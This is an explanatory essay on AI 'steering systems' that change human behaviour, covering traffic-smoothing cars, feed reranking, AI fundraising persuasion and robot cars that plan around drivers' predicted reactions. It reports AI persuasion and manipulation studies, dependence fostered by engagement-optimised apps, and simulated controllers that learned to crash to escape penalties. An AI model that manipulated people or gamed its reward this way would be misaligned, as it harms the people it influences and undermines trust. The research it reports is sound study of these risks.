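# AI systems built to change how people around them behave

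## What it means to build a machine that changes how people act

A steering system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that succeeds only if people change what they do. A fundraising chatbot, for example, fails if it raises no money, however well it writes. Most software can do its job whatever people do next, as a translation program does when its translation is right. Social media feeds, shopping recommendations, sales agents, health coaches and some self-driving cars are steering systems at least part of the time. These systems reach many people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, puts the number of people who encounter AI-generated content every day in the hundreds of millions.

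The subject involves engineering, psychology, ethics and law. Engineers want to know whether the system works, while the people it is meant to influence want to know who chose the goal, whether they agreed to it, and how anyone outside the company could check.

### A car, a feed and a fundraiser

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes lightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and so on until somebody stops. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic, and it can form without an accident or bottleneck. A car that slows early and then keeps a steady pace can break the chain, because the driver behind it no longer needs to brake hard. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round. Waves formed in every run while people drove as usual.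 When the researchers controlled one car's speed with a rule designed to damp the waves, the waves faded and fuel consumption fell by up to 40%. The other drivers did not cause this change, since they had been told to close any gap that opened.

A feed can be adjusted in a similar way. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of the social network X who agreed to install a browser extension. For a week, the extension moved posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic rules lower in some people's feeds and higher in others', and left the control groups' feeds alone. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer of these posts ended about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, while people who saw more ended about 2.5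 degrees colder than theirs.

The third case is an assistant that persuades someone to donate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with an AI model or a professional canvasser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, the model raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers.

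### The loop

All three cases have the same parts: a prediction of how a person will respond, an action, an observation of the response, and a score. The simplest example is an ordinary feed that ranks posts for engagement. The software estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, puts the most likely at the top, records the clicks, and counts each one as a success. It then uses the record to improve its next estimates. Software can predict responses in this sense without understanding the person, for example by using a table of past click rates.

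Often people, rather than the machine, carry out part of the loop. In the ring-road experiments, engineers wrote the speed rule by hand and relied on mathematical models of traffic to predict how human drivers would behave. The rule used the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and a target speed, but no measurements of the drivers behind. The researchers measured those drivers' response afterwards, with a camera in the middle of the ring and fuel loggers in the cars. The fundraising model likewise did not learn from the donations it won. Hackenburg's team instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that earlier research had found effective. A developer can also build the whole loop into the machine. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which training a model directly on whether the user was convinced made it more persuasive.

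Three terms describe how a learning system fits into this loop. The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and training tries to make the score as high as possible. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one for a hypothetical fleet of traffic-smoothing cars at a freeway exit:

$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert - \lVert v_{\text{des}} - v(t)\rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max\,[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

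Here $v_{\text{des}}$ is the speed the operator wants for the traffic as a whole, $v(t)$ is its actual speed, $h_i(t)$ is the gap in front of controlled car $i$, $h_{\max}$ is the gap below which the penalty starts, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the score penalizes tailgating. Suppose the desired speed is 20 metres per second, the traffic is doing 15, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and one controlled car is 10 metres too close to the car ahead. The score is 20 − 5 − 1 = 14. If the traffic reaches 20 and the gap widens to $h_{\max}$, the score rises to 20. If people drive most of the cars, the system has to change how they drive in order to score well, and the formula has no term for whether they mind.

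A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation. One policy from the ring road is to drive at the target speed while the gap ahead is large, shift toward the speed of the car ahead as the gap shrinks, and stop if it gets very small. Engineers can write such a rule themselves, or they can let reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward function, find one. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays real highway journeys, with the aim of lowering energy use. When a policy is learned this way, the operator chooses the reward function and the training finds a way to maximize it, which may be one that nobody would have approved in advance.

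The optimisation horizon is how many steps ahead the system counts reward when choosing an action. For example, a misleading headline might earn three extra clicks today but lose one click on each of the next five days because the reader trusts the site less. The headline is worth +3 with a horizon of one day and −2 with a horizon of a week. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as its example of harm that is missed with a short horizon, and notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A long horizon creates other risks, such as addiction. No recommender can make a person addicted in one step, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes, but a capable one that plans over many steps could work toward it. The 2024 paper,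 which sets out a formal model of changing preferences, concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Influence is a difference

Suppose people give an average of 30 pence of their pound after a neutral chat and 51 pence after talking to the fundraising assistant. The assistant's influence is 21 pence, because people would have given the other 30 anyway. That 30 pence is the baseline, meaning what people would have done or wanted had the system not acted. The 30 pence is invented, but the difference is close to the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Compared with a control chat on a non-political topic, the AI model raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

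A charity that already employs canvassers would instead compare the model with them, and by that measure the model adds 14.7 pence. Both figures are correct for the same conversations, so a claim about influence means little without a stated baseline. An operator can usually find a baseline that makes its system look good.

The definition has two further limits. First, the difference is between groups, since nobody can observe what a particular donor would have given after the other chat. The experiment shows that the assistant raised donations, but it cannot show that the assistant made any one person give. Second, an effect measured at one time may not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new donation decision and could detect no effect of either the model or the canvassers.

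Choosing the baseline takes more judgement than it may seem. The person's state before the encounter is a poor baseline because people change without anyone's interference. Many changes also do them good, as Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023. For example, a news recommender that updates a reader's beliefs has helped the reader stay informed. The 2024 paper instead compares what happens under the system with what would have happened had the system done nothing. This works tolerably for the car, where doing nothing means leaving a person at the controls, and for the assistant, where it means no chat. I am less sure that "doing nothing" means anything for the feed.

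 Posts have to appear in some order, and newest-first is as much a choice as any other.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the baseline vary with the setting, so for educational software it could be a human tutor. Experimenters also choose a baseline, and their results depend on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies at Google DeepMind in which the control group read information cards that already favoured one side. The results therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than comparing it with a control group that reads nothing.

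### Purpose and side effect

A tutoring program is worth paying for only if it changes its pupils. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots at all. Influence can also be a side effect of optimizing for something else. A feed that ranks posts for engagement is designed to influence what people click, but it may also change their political feelings unintentionally. The X experiment studied that suspected side effect directly.

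Side effects are easy to miss because nobody is measuring them. In the experiment, feelings toward the other party changed but rates of sharing and liking did not change significantly, so an operator who watched only the usual engagement figures would have missed the effect. Stern and colleagues warn that the car could also have a side effect on a wider road, where too large a gap in front of it may tempt other drivers to change lanes.

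A system can also have harmful side effects that nobody intended. A model that learns from human writing can pick up manipulative habits from it. A recommender that learns from watch time might favour long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on one are reluctant to stop. Both examples come from a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, who add that an incentive of this kind does not prove the system acts on it, since limited data or training may keep it from learning how. Bengio and colleagues cite multiple studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence.

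### Operators, users and bystanders

The operator is whoever deploys a steering system and sets its goal. A target is a person whose behaviour the operator intends to change. A user is someone who chose to use the system, and may or may not be a target. A bystander is a target who never chose to deal with the system.

With an ordinary feed, the platform is the operator and the user is the target. With the car, the user sits inside and the targets are bystanders in the vehicles behind. With the fundraising assistant, the target is a user if the donor opens the charity's chat window, and a bystander if the charity messages the donor unprompted.

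"Do what the user wants" is a sensible first rule for an assistant, but it works badly when the target is someone else. A supporter of the charity might ask her assistant to persuade her brother to give, when he may want to be left alone. A system that considers only the user's wishes puts hers ahead of his without weighing the two. The rule also gives no way to rank the competing wishes on the road, where the person in the smoothing car may want to arrive sooner, the drivers behind may want the gap closed, and a highway authority may want less fuel burned.

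Much current design makes the problem hard to see. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It describes a "single-user assumption", under which information and authority are organised around one person even when the assistant's work affects others. Its term "non-user" covers people, such as the brother, whom the assistant affects through stored information, through sensors in a shared room, or through its outputs and actions.

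*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, draws a distinction that helps somewhat. Claude is to give weight to the instructions of its principals, chiefly the businesses that build on it and their users. It is to give weight to the interests of third parties, but not to take orders from them. The brother is a third party, so Claude should consider his interest in being left alone, but it must still judge how much that interest counts against his sister's request.

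### Kinds of influence

How far a system moves people is one matter, and how it moves them is another. Five working definitions cover most of the ground:

- Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject.
- Manipulation is influence that gets round a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it.
- Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false.
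- Coercion is pressure through threats, imposed costs or the forced removal of options.
- A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing options or changing their costs much.

Researchers classify influence in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies influence on AI agents, sorts it into persuasion, deception and coercion, and defines coercion by its effect on the target's incentives.

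The main disagreement is over what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often define it as influencing someone toward a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A person can also be aware of an influence without reasoning soundly about it, as a gambler may know exactly how a slot machine exploits him and keep playing.

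Whether the reordering in the feed experiment counts as a nudge or as manipulation depends on the definition. It resembles a nudge because the extension deleted nothing, and anyone who scrolled far enough would reach the demoted posts. But 74.2% of participants reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds were not reordered, and all participants had agreed to take part in a study. If a platform reordered feeds this way without telling users, a definition based on awareness could count it as manipulation.

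The fundraising assistant worked by offering facts, which seems safer, but in the companion experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. When people are free to inspect the evidence but cannot do so in practice, offering it meets the definition of rational persuasion only formally. The car fits the list worst of all, because it offers no reasons, hides no facts and makes no threats, yet a driver stuck behind it in a single lane has to slow down.

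Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that influence aimed at better health or learning may still use manipulative means if it bypasses reasoning or consent. Theories of manipulation disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulative, and the choice among them has practical consequences. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

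A team that has settled on a definition still has to measure both propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with it. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A system that rarely uses manipulative techniques may therefore influence people more than one that uses them constantly.

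## Cars that smooth the traffic around them

The traffic-smoothing car is an extreme case. It uses no manipulative technique, but the drivers behind it have to drive more steadily whether or not they notice anything unusual about it.

### How a wave grows, and how one car damps it

In a lane of closely spaced cars moving at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), one driver might slow by 2 metres per second and then recover. The driver behind reacts a moment late, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to drive slower than the car ahead for a while to restore it.

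Suppose cars are travelling at 15 metres per second when one slows by 2 metres per second, and each driver behind it slows by 10% more than the one ahead (the 10% is invented to keep the arithmetic easy). The $n$th driver behind slows by $2 \times 1.1^n$ metres per second, which passes 15 at the 22nd driver, who has to stop. Engineers call a line of cars string-unstable if small disturbances grow like this as they pass from car to car. Once some cars have stopped, others join the back of the queue while those at the front pull away, so the jam travels backwards.

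A car with extra space ahead can interrupt this growth. Suppose the tenth car behind has left a larger gap than usual. When the car ahead slows by 4.7 metres per second, the tenth car can let the gap shrink and slow by only 1 metre per second. The next driver reacts only to that smaller slowdown, and at the same 10% growth it would take another 29 drivers for the wave to bring anyone to a stop. Another smoothing car somewhere in that stretch would shrink the wave again, so a few such cars might be enough. Stern and colleagues put the share needed at less than 5%.

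A smoothing car needs empty road ahead of it to keep moving when the car in front stops. If the car in front stands still for 20 seconds and the smoothing car keeps rolling at 5 metres per second, the smoothing car uses up 100 metres of empty lane. It opens that gap beforehand by not speeding up when the car in front does. The drivers behind also miss that burst of speed before the next stop, but they brake less and, in principle, cover the same distance in the same time.

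### The ring road

Stern and colleagues ran three experiments on their circular track, each lasting about seven to ten minutes. Each time they let a wave form, waited at least 45 seconds, and then changed how one car drove. In run A, a computer held that car to a target speed that an observer chose. In run B, a trained human driver followed the same kind of instruction. In run C, the computer had no outside help and aimed for the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, or about one lap.

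The table compares traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period of control. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars, and throughput is the number of cars passing a point per hour.

| Run | Control of the smoothing car | Speed variation | Fuel | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (21 cars) | Computer, with an observer's target speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
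| B (21 cars) | Human driver, with an observer's target speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C (22 cars) | Computer alone | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Reports of these experiments give two pairs of figures, which come from different runs. In run C, fuel use fell by 27.9% and hard braking by 74.4% (Stern and colleagues give the fuel saving as both 27.9% and 28.1%, apparently because of rounding). Piccoli, a member of the same team, later quoted 43% less fuel and 98% less heavy braking in *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Those figures match run A, although Piccoli gives 22 cars and run A had 21.

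Run A's result is a peak, measured over 55 seconds at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second, when the cars burned 14.1 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with 24.6 during the wave. When the researchers returned to the same target speed about a minute later, the cars burned 16.7 litres, a saving of 32%. At a target of 6.5 metres per second, fewer cars got round per hour than during the wave, and at 8, the smoothing car kept catching up with the traffic ahead and a wave returned.

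The fuel saving also depends on the baseline. The traffic in run C burned 17.7 litres per 100 kilometres before its wave formed. It burned 20.9 while the computer was driving, because another wave formed and faded during that time. That was 28% less than in a full wave but 18% more than in the smooth traffic at the start.

In Run B, a human driver with a speedometer and an instruction to hold 16 miles per hour cut fuel use by 22%. Much of the benefit comes from the style of driving, which a person can achieve without automation.

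The ring was also a favourable place to try the idea. It had one lane, so nobody could cut in. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) report in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that all the traffic moved at under 30 miles per hour, with about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a typical freeway. Because the ring had so many more waves to remove, a percentage saving measured there is a poor guide to the saving on a highway.

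### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In 2019 several of the ring-road researchers and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, formed the CIRCLES consortium. During the week of 14 November 2022, the consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Piccoli reports that the team trained more than 150 drivers for the five days. The drivers steered while the automation handled speed. They drove in loops, and the learned controller worked only westbound, where the morning congestion was.

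The test coincided with the debut of I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on 40 roadside poles that covers every lane of a 4.2-mile stretch. The Tennessee Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt University had completed it a month earlier. The system tracks more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so researchers can see how the drivers around a smoothing car respond without putting equipment in their cars.

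*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a control system with two levels. A central program called the Speed Planner calculated target speeds for the road and sent them to the cars over the mobile phone network. It drew partly on INRIX, a commercial service that supplies average speeds for segments of about half a mile. Those data arrive about three minutes late and combine all the lanes, so a wave may have moved on by the time they reach the planner. The planner therefore also used the speed and position that the test cars sent every second.

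A program in each car then adjusted its driving to follow the target speed. The fleet included Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota models. The program could request acceleration directly on the Toyotas, but on the others it could change only the settings of the standard adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller that ran on the Nissans. The controller chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds, and the manufacturer's cruise control adjusted the car's speed to those settings. After drivers complained that the control was uncomfortable, the team limited each speed setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second.

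Its inputs were:

- the car's speed, recent accelerations and current cruise settings;
- the planner's target speed and the largest gap it recommended;
- a yes-or-no signal for whether another car was within about 80 metres ahead;
- below 60 miles per hour, the car's recent speeds and speed requests, and the target speeds 200, 500 and 1,000 metres down the road.

As on the ring road, the controller's inputs include nothing about the drivers behind. It learned to account for their behaviour by training in a simulator, where a lead car replayed speeds recorded on a real journey on I-24, the automated car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the automated car. A standard formula set each simulated driver's acceleration based on their speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front, with values that made traffic waves grow. The controller therefore learned what works on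 a line of typical drivers, which is easier than planning around one particular person.

### The reward function and its early failures

The version that went on the road earned this reward at each step:

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4 P_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the automated car's acceleration, $v_t$ is its speed and $v_t^{\text{target}}$ is the speed the planner suggests. $E_t^i$ is the fuel car $i$ is burning at that moment, and the sum covers the automated car and the human drivers behind it. $P_t$ is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set how much each penalty counts.

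The team succeeded only after several attempts. Its original formula penalised only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration. Simulated cars therefore lost points at every step of a drive and learned to crash, which ended the penalties. They also left very large gaps. The researchers added a bonus of 1 for each step and a penalty for extreme gaps, but the crashes continued. Most of the resulting controllers made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for the automated car saved none for the traffic as a whole.

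The crashes stopped once the team had the system account for the fuel used by the 24 drivers behind the automated car and plan further ahead. In simulation, fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole group and 27% for the automated car. The car now kept the widest gap it could, so the team also penalised gap size, which reduced the gaps to a reasonable size.

Engineers could find these faults because a crash in a simulator is obvious. A subtler fault appeared on an open road, where the controller designed for low speeds slowed traffic from 72 miles per hour to about 50, which cut fuel use by 25% or more. This was a success if judged only by fuel use. The team avoided the slowdown by switching to a separate controller above 60 miles per hour, which left speed and fuel use almost unchanged.

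The final formula accounts for the drivers behind only through the fuel they use. The target speed protects them from crawling along, and the gap limits keep the car within what Jang and colleagues call "socially-acceptable" distances, but no term measures how late those drivers arrive.

### Simulated and measured savings

Jang and colleagues simulated the combined controller with 4% of the cars automated, and the fuel saving depended heavily on the traffic. In traffic with a travelling wave, average fuel economy rose from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on the version of the planner, cutting fuel use per mile by 18% or 23%. The controller saved no fuel on an open road and only about 3% at a bottleneck, though 15% more cars got through the bottleneck.

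In 2025 Berkeley's AI research group, BAIR, reported an energy saving of 15 to 20% from the road test. Ji and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the test, list a lower saving of 12 to 16% for the learned controller from field data, compared with 35% in simulation.

Both ranges are best treated as approximate. On the ring, loggers in every car recorded fuel use. On the highway, nobody could install loggers in the commuters' cars, and the field figure that Ji and colleagues list comes from a model that estimates fuel use from a car's movements. The choice of model can greatly change the estimate. Their list puts the ring-road saving at 15% using a US government emissions model, compared with the 42.5% that the loggers recorded in run A.

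It is also hard to know what the traffic would have done without the test cars. On the ring, the researchers could compare the same drivers a few minutes apart, but on I-24 they had five mornings, each with different traffic. They also kept changing the system, since Lee and colleagues designed it to let the team use one day's results to choose the next day's controller. That is a sensible way to improve a controller, but it leaves fewer comparable days for measuring its effect.

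A saving in the low teens is plausible on this evidence. The upper end of BAIR's range has much weaker support, and five days of changing traffic are too few to show what a permanent fleet would save.

### How much there is to save

Ji and colleagues calculated how much pollution traffic waves cause and how much of it smoother driving could remove, without testing a controller. They used I-24 MOTION data from nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024, leaving out holidays and other unusual days, and reconstructed more than 500,000 journeys from the recorded speeds.

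For each journey, the researchers computed a smoother alternative with the same start, finish and travel time. The imaginary car could never get ahead of the real one, since that would mean driving through the traffic in front, and it could never fall more than a set distance behind. Within those limits, they kept the imaginary car's speed as constant as possible. They then used the government model to estimate the emissions of both journeys.

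With a limit of 0.1 mile (about 160 metres), carbon dioxide from passenger cars fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides fell by 29% to 36%. Carbon dioxide from trucks fell more, by about 26% to 32%, because getting a heavy vehicle moving again takes more energy.

Even a limit of 0.02 mile, about 32 metres of extra space, gave cuts of 6% to 11%. This is encouraging because modest gaps are easier to keep in real traffic. The daily figure ranged from 2.5% to 17.5%, and the worst day had a serious incident and several closed lanes. Smoothing works better on mild waves than on deep jams.

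These estimates of the potential benefit could be too high or too low. The calculation uses information about the whole journey, including slowdowns that a real car could not foresee, which raises the estimates. But it smooths one car at a time and leaves out any benefit to the drivers behind, which lowers them. It also fixes the travel time in advance, so it cannot show whether smoothing delays anyone.

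### Who gains and who waits

Removing a wave completely can require a gap of up to 0.2 mile, or 320 metres. Few drivers in rush hour will leave that much road empty. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, other cars moved into the gap and impatient drivers tailgated the smoothing car.

When another driver cuts in front of a smoothing car, it undoes some of the smoothing. The gap ahead shrinks, so the smoothing car has to slow down to rebuild it, and the driver behind has to slow down too. If the smoothing car reacts too sharply, it can start a new traffic wave. For the cars whose acceleration they controlled directly, Lee and colleagues wrote a separate routine that gently restores a safe distance after a cut-in. On the other cars, the manufacturer's cruise control handled cut-ins.

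Cutting in also delays some drivers and saves time for others. If a lane carries 2,000 cars an hour, one passes every 1.8 seconds, so each car that moves into the gap delays everyone behind it by about that long and saves drivers in the lane it left roughly the same amount. A single cut-in hardly matters, but a smoothing car that attracts a steady stream of them slows its own lane and benefits the drivers who change lanes.

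The average delay looks small. In the simulated wave with the largest fuel saving, average speed fell from 40.1 to 39.2 miles per hour, which adds about nine seconds over the 4.2 miles that the cameras cover. But drivers on a highway may not share the delay evenly, since the driver directly behind the smoothing car may lose time while someone in the next lane gains it. The ring road could not show this because cars on a single-lane ring cannot pass each other, so every driver gains or loses almost the same distance.

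Fuel savings are uneven too. Trucks can save the most fuel, and in the 2024 data the potential savings were greater in the right-hand lanes, where more trucks travel, than in the left-hand lanes. The learned controller's reward function averages fuel use over the whole group, so a large saving for one driver can outweigh a small loss for several others.

### Who approved the test, and who knew about it

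The US Department of Energy funded the research behind the highway test. Its published milestones include two go/no-go decisions before the full-scale test: the controller had to save energy in simulation, and a medium-sized group of cars had to carry out computer commands. Tennessee's transportation department helped build the camera system, and Nissan, General Motors and Toyota took part. Any of these organizations may have had a say in whether the test went ahead, but it is unclear which body formally approved it or whether anyone reviewed it on behalf of the other drivers on the road.

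To reduce the risk of a crash, the team tested the software in simulation and on practice drives along the route, put a trained driver in every car, and kept the learned controller's speed requests between 20 and 73 miles per hour. The documented precautions did not include telling commuters that the car ahead was part of an experiment.

It is also unclear whether the surrounding drivers were told about the test. They were unlikely to work it out, since the test cars were ordinary models with people at the wheel. This matters for the argument over bystanders' consent, because people who do not know about a test cannot object to it or take another road. The drivers on the ring, by contrast, were university employees who had instructions and knew that one car would switch between manual and automatic control. The researchers asked them not to guess which mode it was in.

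## Robots that plan around people's predicted reactions

A car can smooth traffic without predicting what any particular driver will do. Merging into a busy lane is harder, because the car gets in only if one particular driver makes room.

Autonomous cars usually forecast where another car will go and keep clear of it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued that this tends to make autonomous cars defensive and hard to understand. The forecast assumes that the other driver will do the same thing whatever the autonomous car does. Their method instead predicts the driver's next move based on what the autonomous car does.

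### Two nested problems

The method solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem belongs to the driver, who picks the best response to whatever the car does:

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

The outer problem belongs to the robot car, which picks its plan knowing that each plan will bring its own response:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

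Here $x$ is the current position and speed of both cars, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the steering and acceleration of the robot and the human over the next few moments, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their reward functions. "Arg max" means the choice that makes the reward largest. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

Suppose an autonomous car is slightly ahead of a driver in the next lane. The car can wait or merge in front of her, and she can hold her speed or brake. The scores are invented:

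| Car | Driver | Driver's score | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Holds speed | 10 | 2 |
| Waits | Brakes | 6 | 4 |
| Merges | Holds speed | −50 | −100 |
| Merges | Brakes | 5 | 9 |

If the car waits, the other driver's best response is to hold her speed, for a payoff of 10 rather than 6. If the car merges, her best response is to brake, for a payoff of 5 rather than −50. The car therefore compares its own payoffs of 2 for waiting and 9 for merging, and merges. A planner that assumed she would hold her speed regardless would compare 2 for waiting with −100 for merging, and wait.

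The merge lowers the driver's score from 10 points to 5. The car uses her scores only to predict what she will do, so it does not count her loss against the plan.

Real steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a planner cannot list every option in a table. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, explains how the planner improves a draft plan in small steps, using the slope of its reward:

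$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is the indirect effect through the driver, which is how far her response shifts multiplied by how much that shift affects the car's objective. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles omits the second term. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then plans again from the new situation.

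Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the driver's reward function from recordings of people driving in a simulator. The function scores driving on features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the technique chooses weights for those features that make the recorded behaviour likely.

In a full two-player game, the driver would also try to influence the car. Sadigh left this out because solving such a game takes too much computation and because people do not solve games in everyday tasks. In the simplified model, the driver foresees the car's plan over a short horizon and chooses the best response to it. Sadigh concedes in the thesis that this model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

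### What the first cars did

Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward function only rewarded the car for driving fast and safely. In the other condition, Sadigh added a term for a particular effect on the human driver.

When the added term penalised people's speed, the car merged in front of them and they slowed down. When the term rewarded moving people sideways, the car straddled two lanes and they steered toward the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly and more people went first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. People's speeds changed in the intended direction but did not exactly match the model's predictions.

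These results show that a robot can use the second term in the slope to find actions that actually change how people behave. The tests involved only one car and one driver at a time, in a simulator where a crash could not injure anyone.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

In the merging example, the car's plan depends on the driver braking. Let $p$ be the probability that she is looking at her phone and holds her speed. The expected value of merging is then $9(1-p) - 100p$, which is higher than the value of waiting only if $p$ is below about 6.4%. The car should therefore wait even if there is a 90% chance that she will brake.

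The car can reduce its uncertainty about the other driver by edging toward her lane and observing her response. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up, while a distracted one may carry on as before. Sadigh tested this with eight people, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car that edged toward them identified their state more accurately than a car that only observed. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), describes a car that abandons the merge if it detects a distracted driver.

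Testing a driver's reactions can correct errors that watching alone would not. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an autonomous car doing 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.9, because the driver had no chance to go faster. A car that varied its own driving estimated it at 23.6. The drawback is that the car experiments on a bystander, and the people it most needs to identify are those least ready to react.

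Better estimates of attention or preferred speed do not help if the model is wrong about how people choose. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) found that people deciding whether to accelerate or stop at a traffic light preferred to stop, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was the better bet. A model that allowed for people's attitudes to risk predicted their choices better than one that assumed they were roughly rational. A car following close behind that expected them to accelerate could run into the back of them.

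### Drivers learn too

Even an accurate model of people's reactions can go out of date. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), people met the same kind of car, designed to influence them, 36 times: 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's reward function favoured slowing the person down and penalised collisions. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

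The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove in a simulator with a wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far each person got along the road. The drivers first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so that the researchers would not mistake ordinary improvement at the game for resistance to the car.

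The car's influence faded in both groups. Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first, and the simulator drivers got significantly further. The exception was the online roundabout, where the change was not significant. People there had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

The merging table shows how this can happen. Suppose the driver learns that the car always backs off if she holds her speed. The value to her of holding her speed rises from −50 to about 10, so she stops braking. The planner's model still uses −50, so it keeps trying a move that no longer works.

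The scoring system probably sped up this learning, since participants had a clear incentive to get past the car and nothing to fear from a crash. On real roads, a fleet running the same software would give people repeated practice against the same driving behavior, even though a driver might meet any one autonomous car only once.

### Planning for people who adapt

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, extend the model of the person to include this learning. They call a robot's policy influential if it earns more expected reward than the robot's initial policy and if the person behaves differently from their own baseline policy when the robot uses it.

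This definition is narrower than one that counts any difference from a baseline as influence. If an autonomous car makes drivers angrier without improving its own score, the change does not count as influence. The definition also does not depend on whether the person gains or loses.

The framework describes the person with three equations:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
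$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

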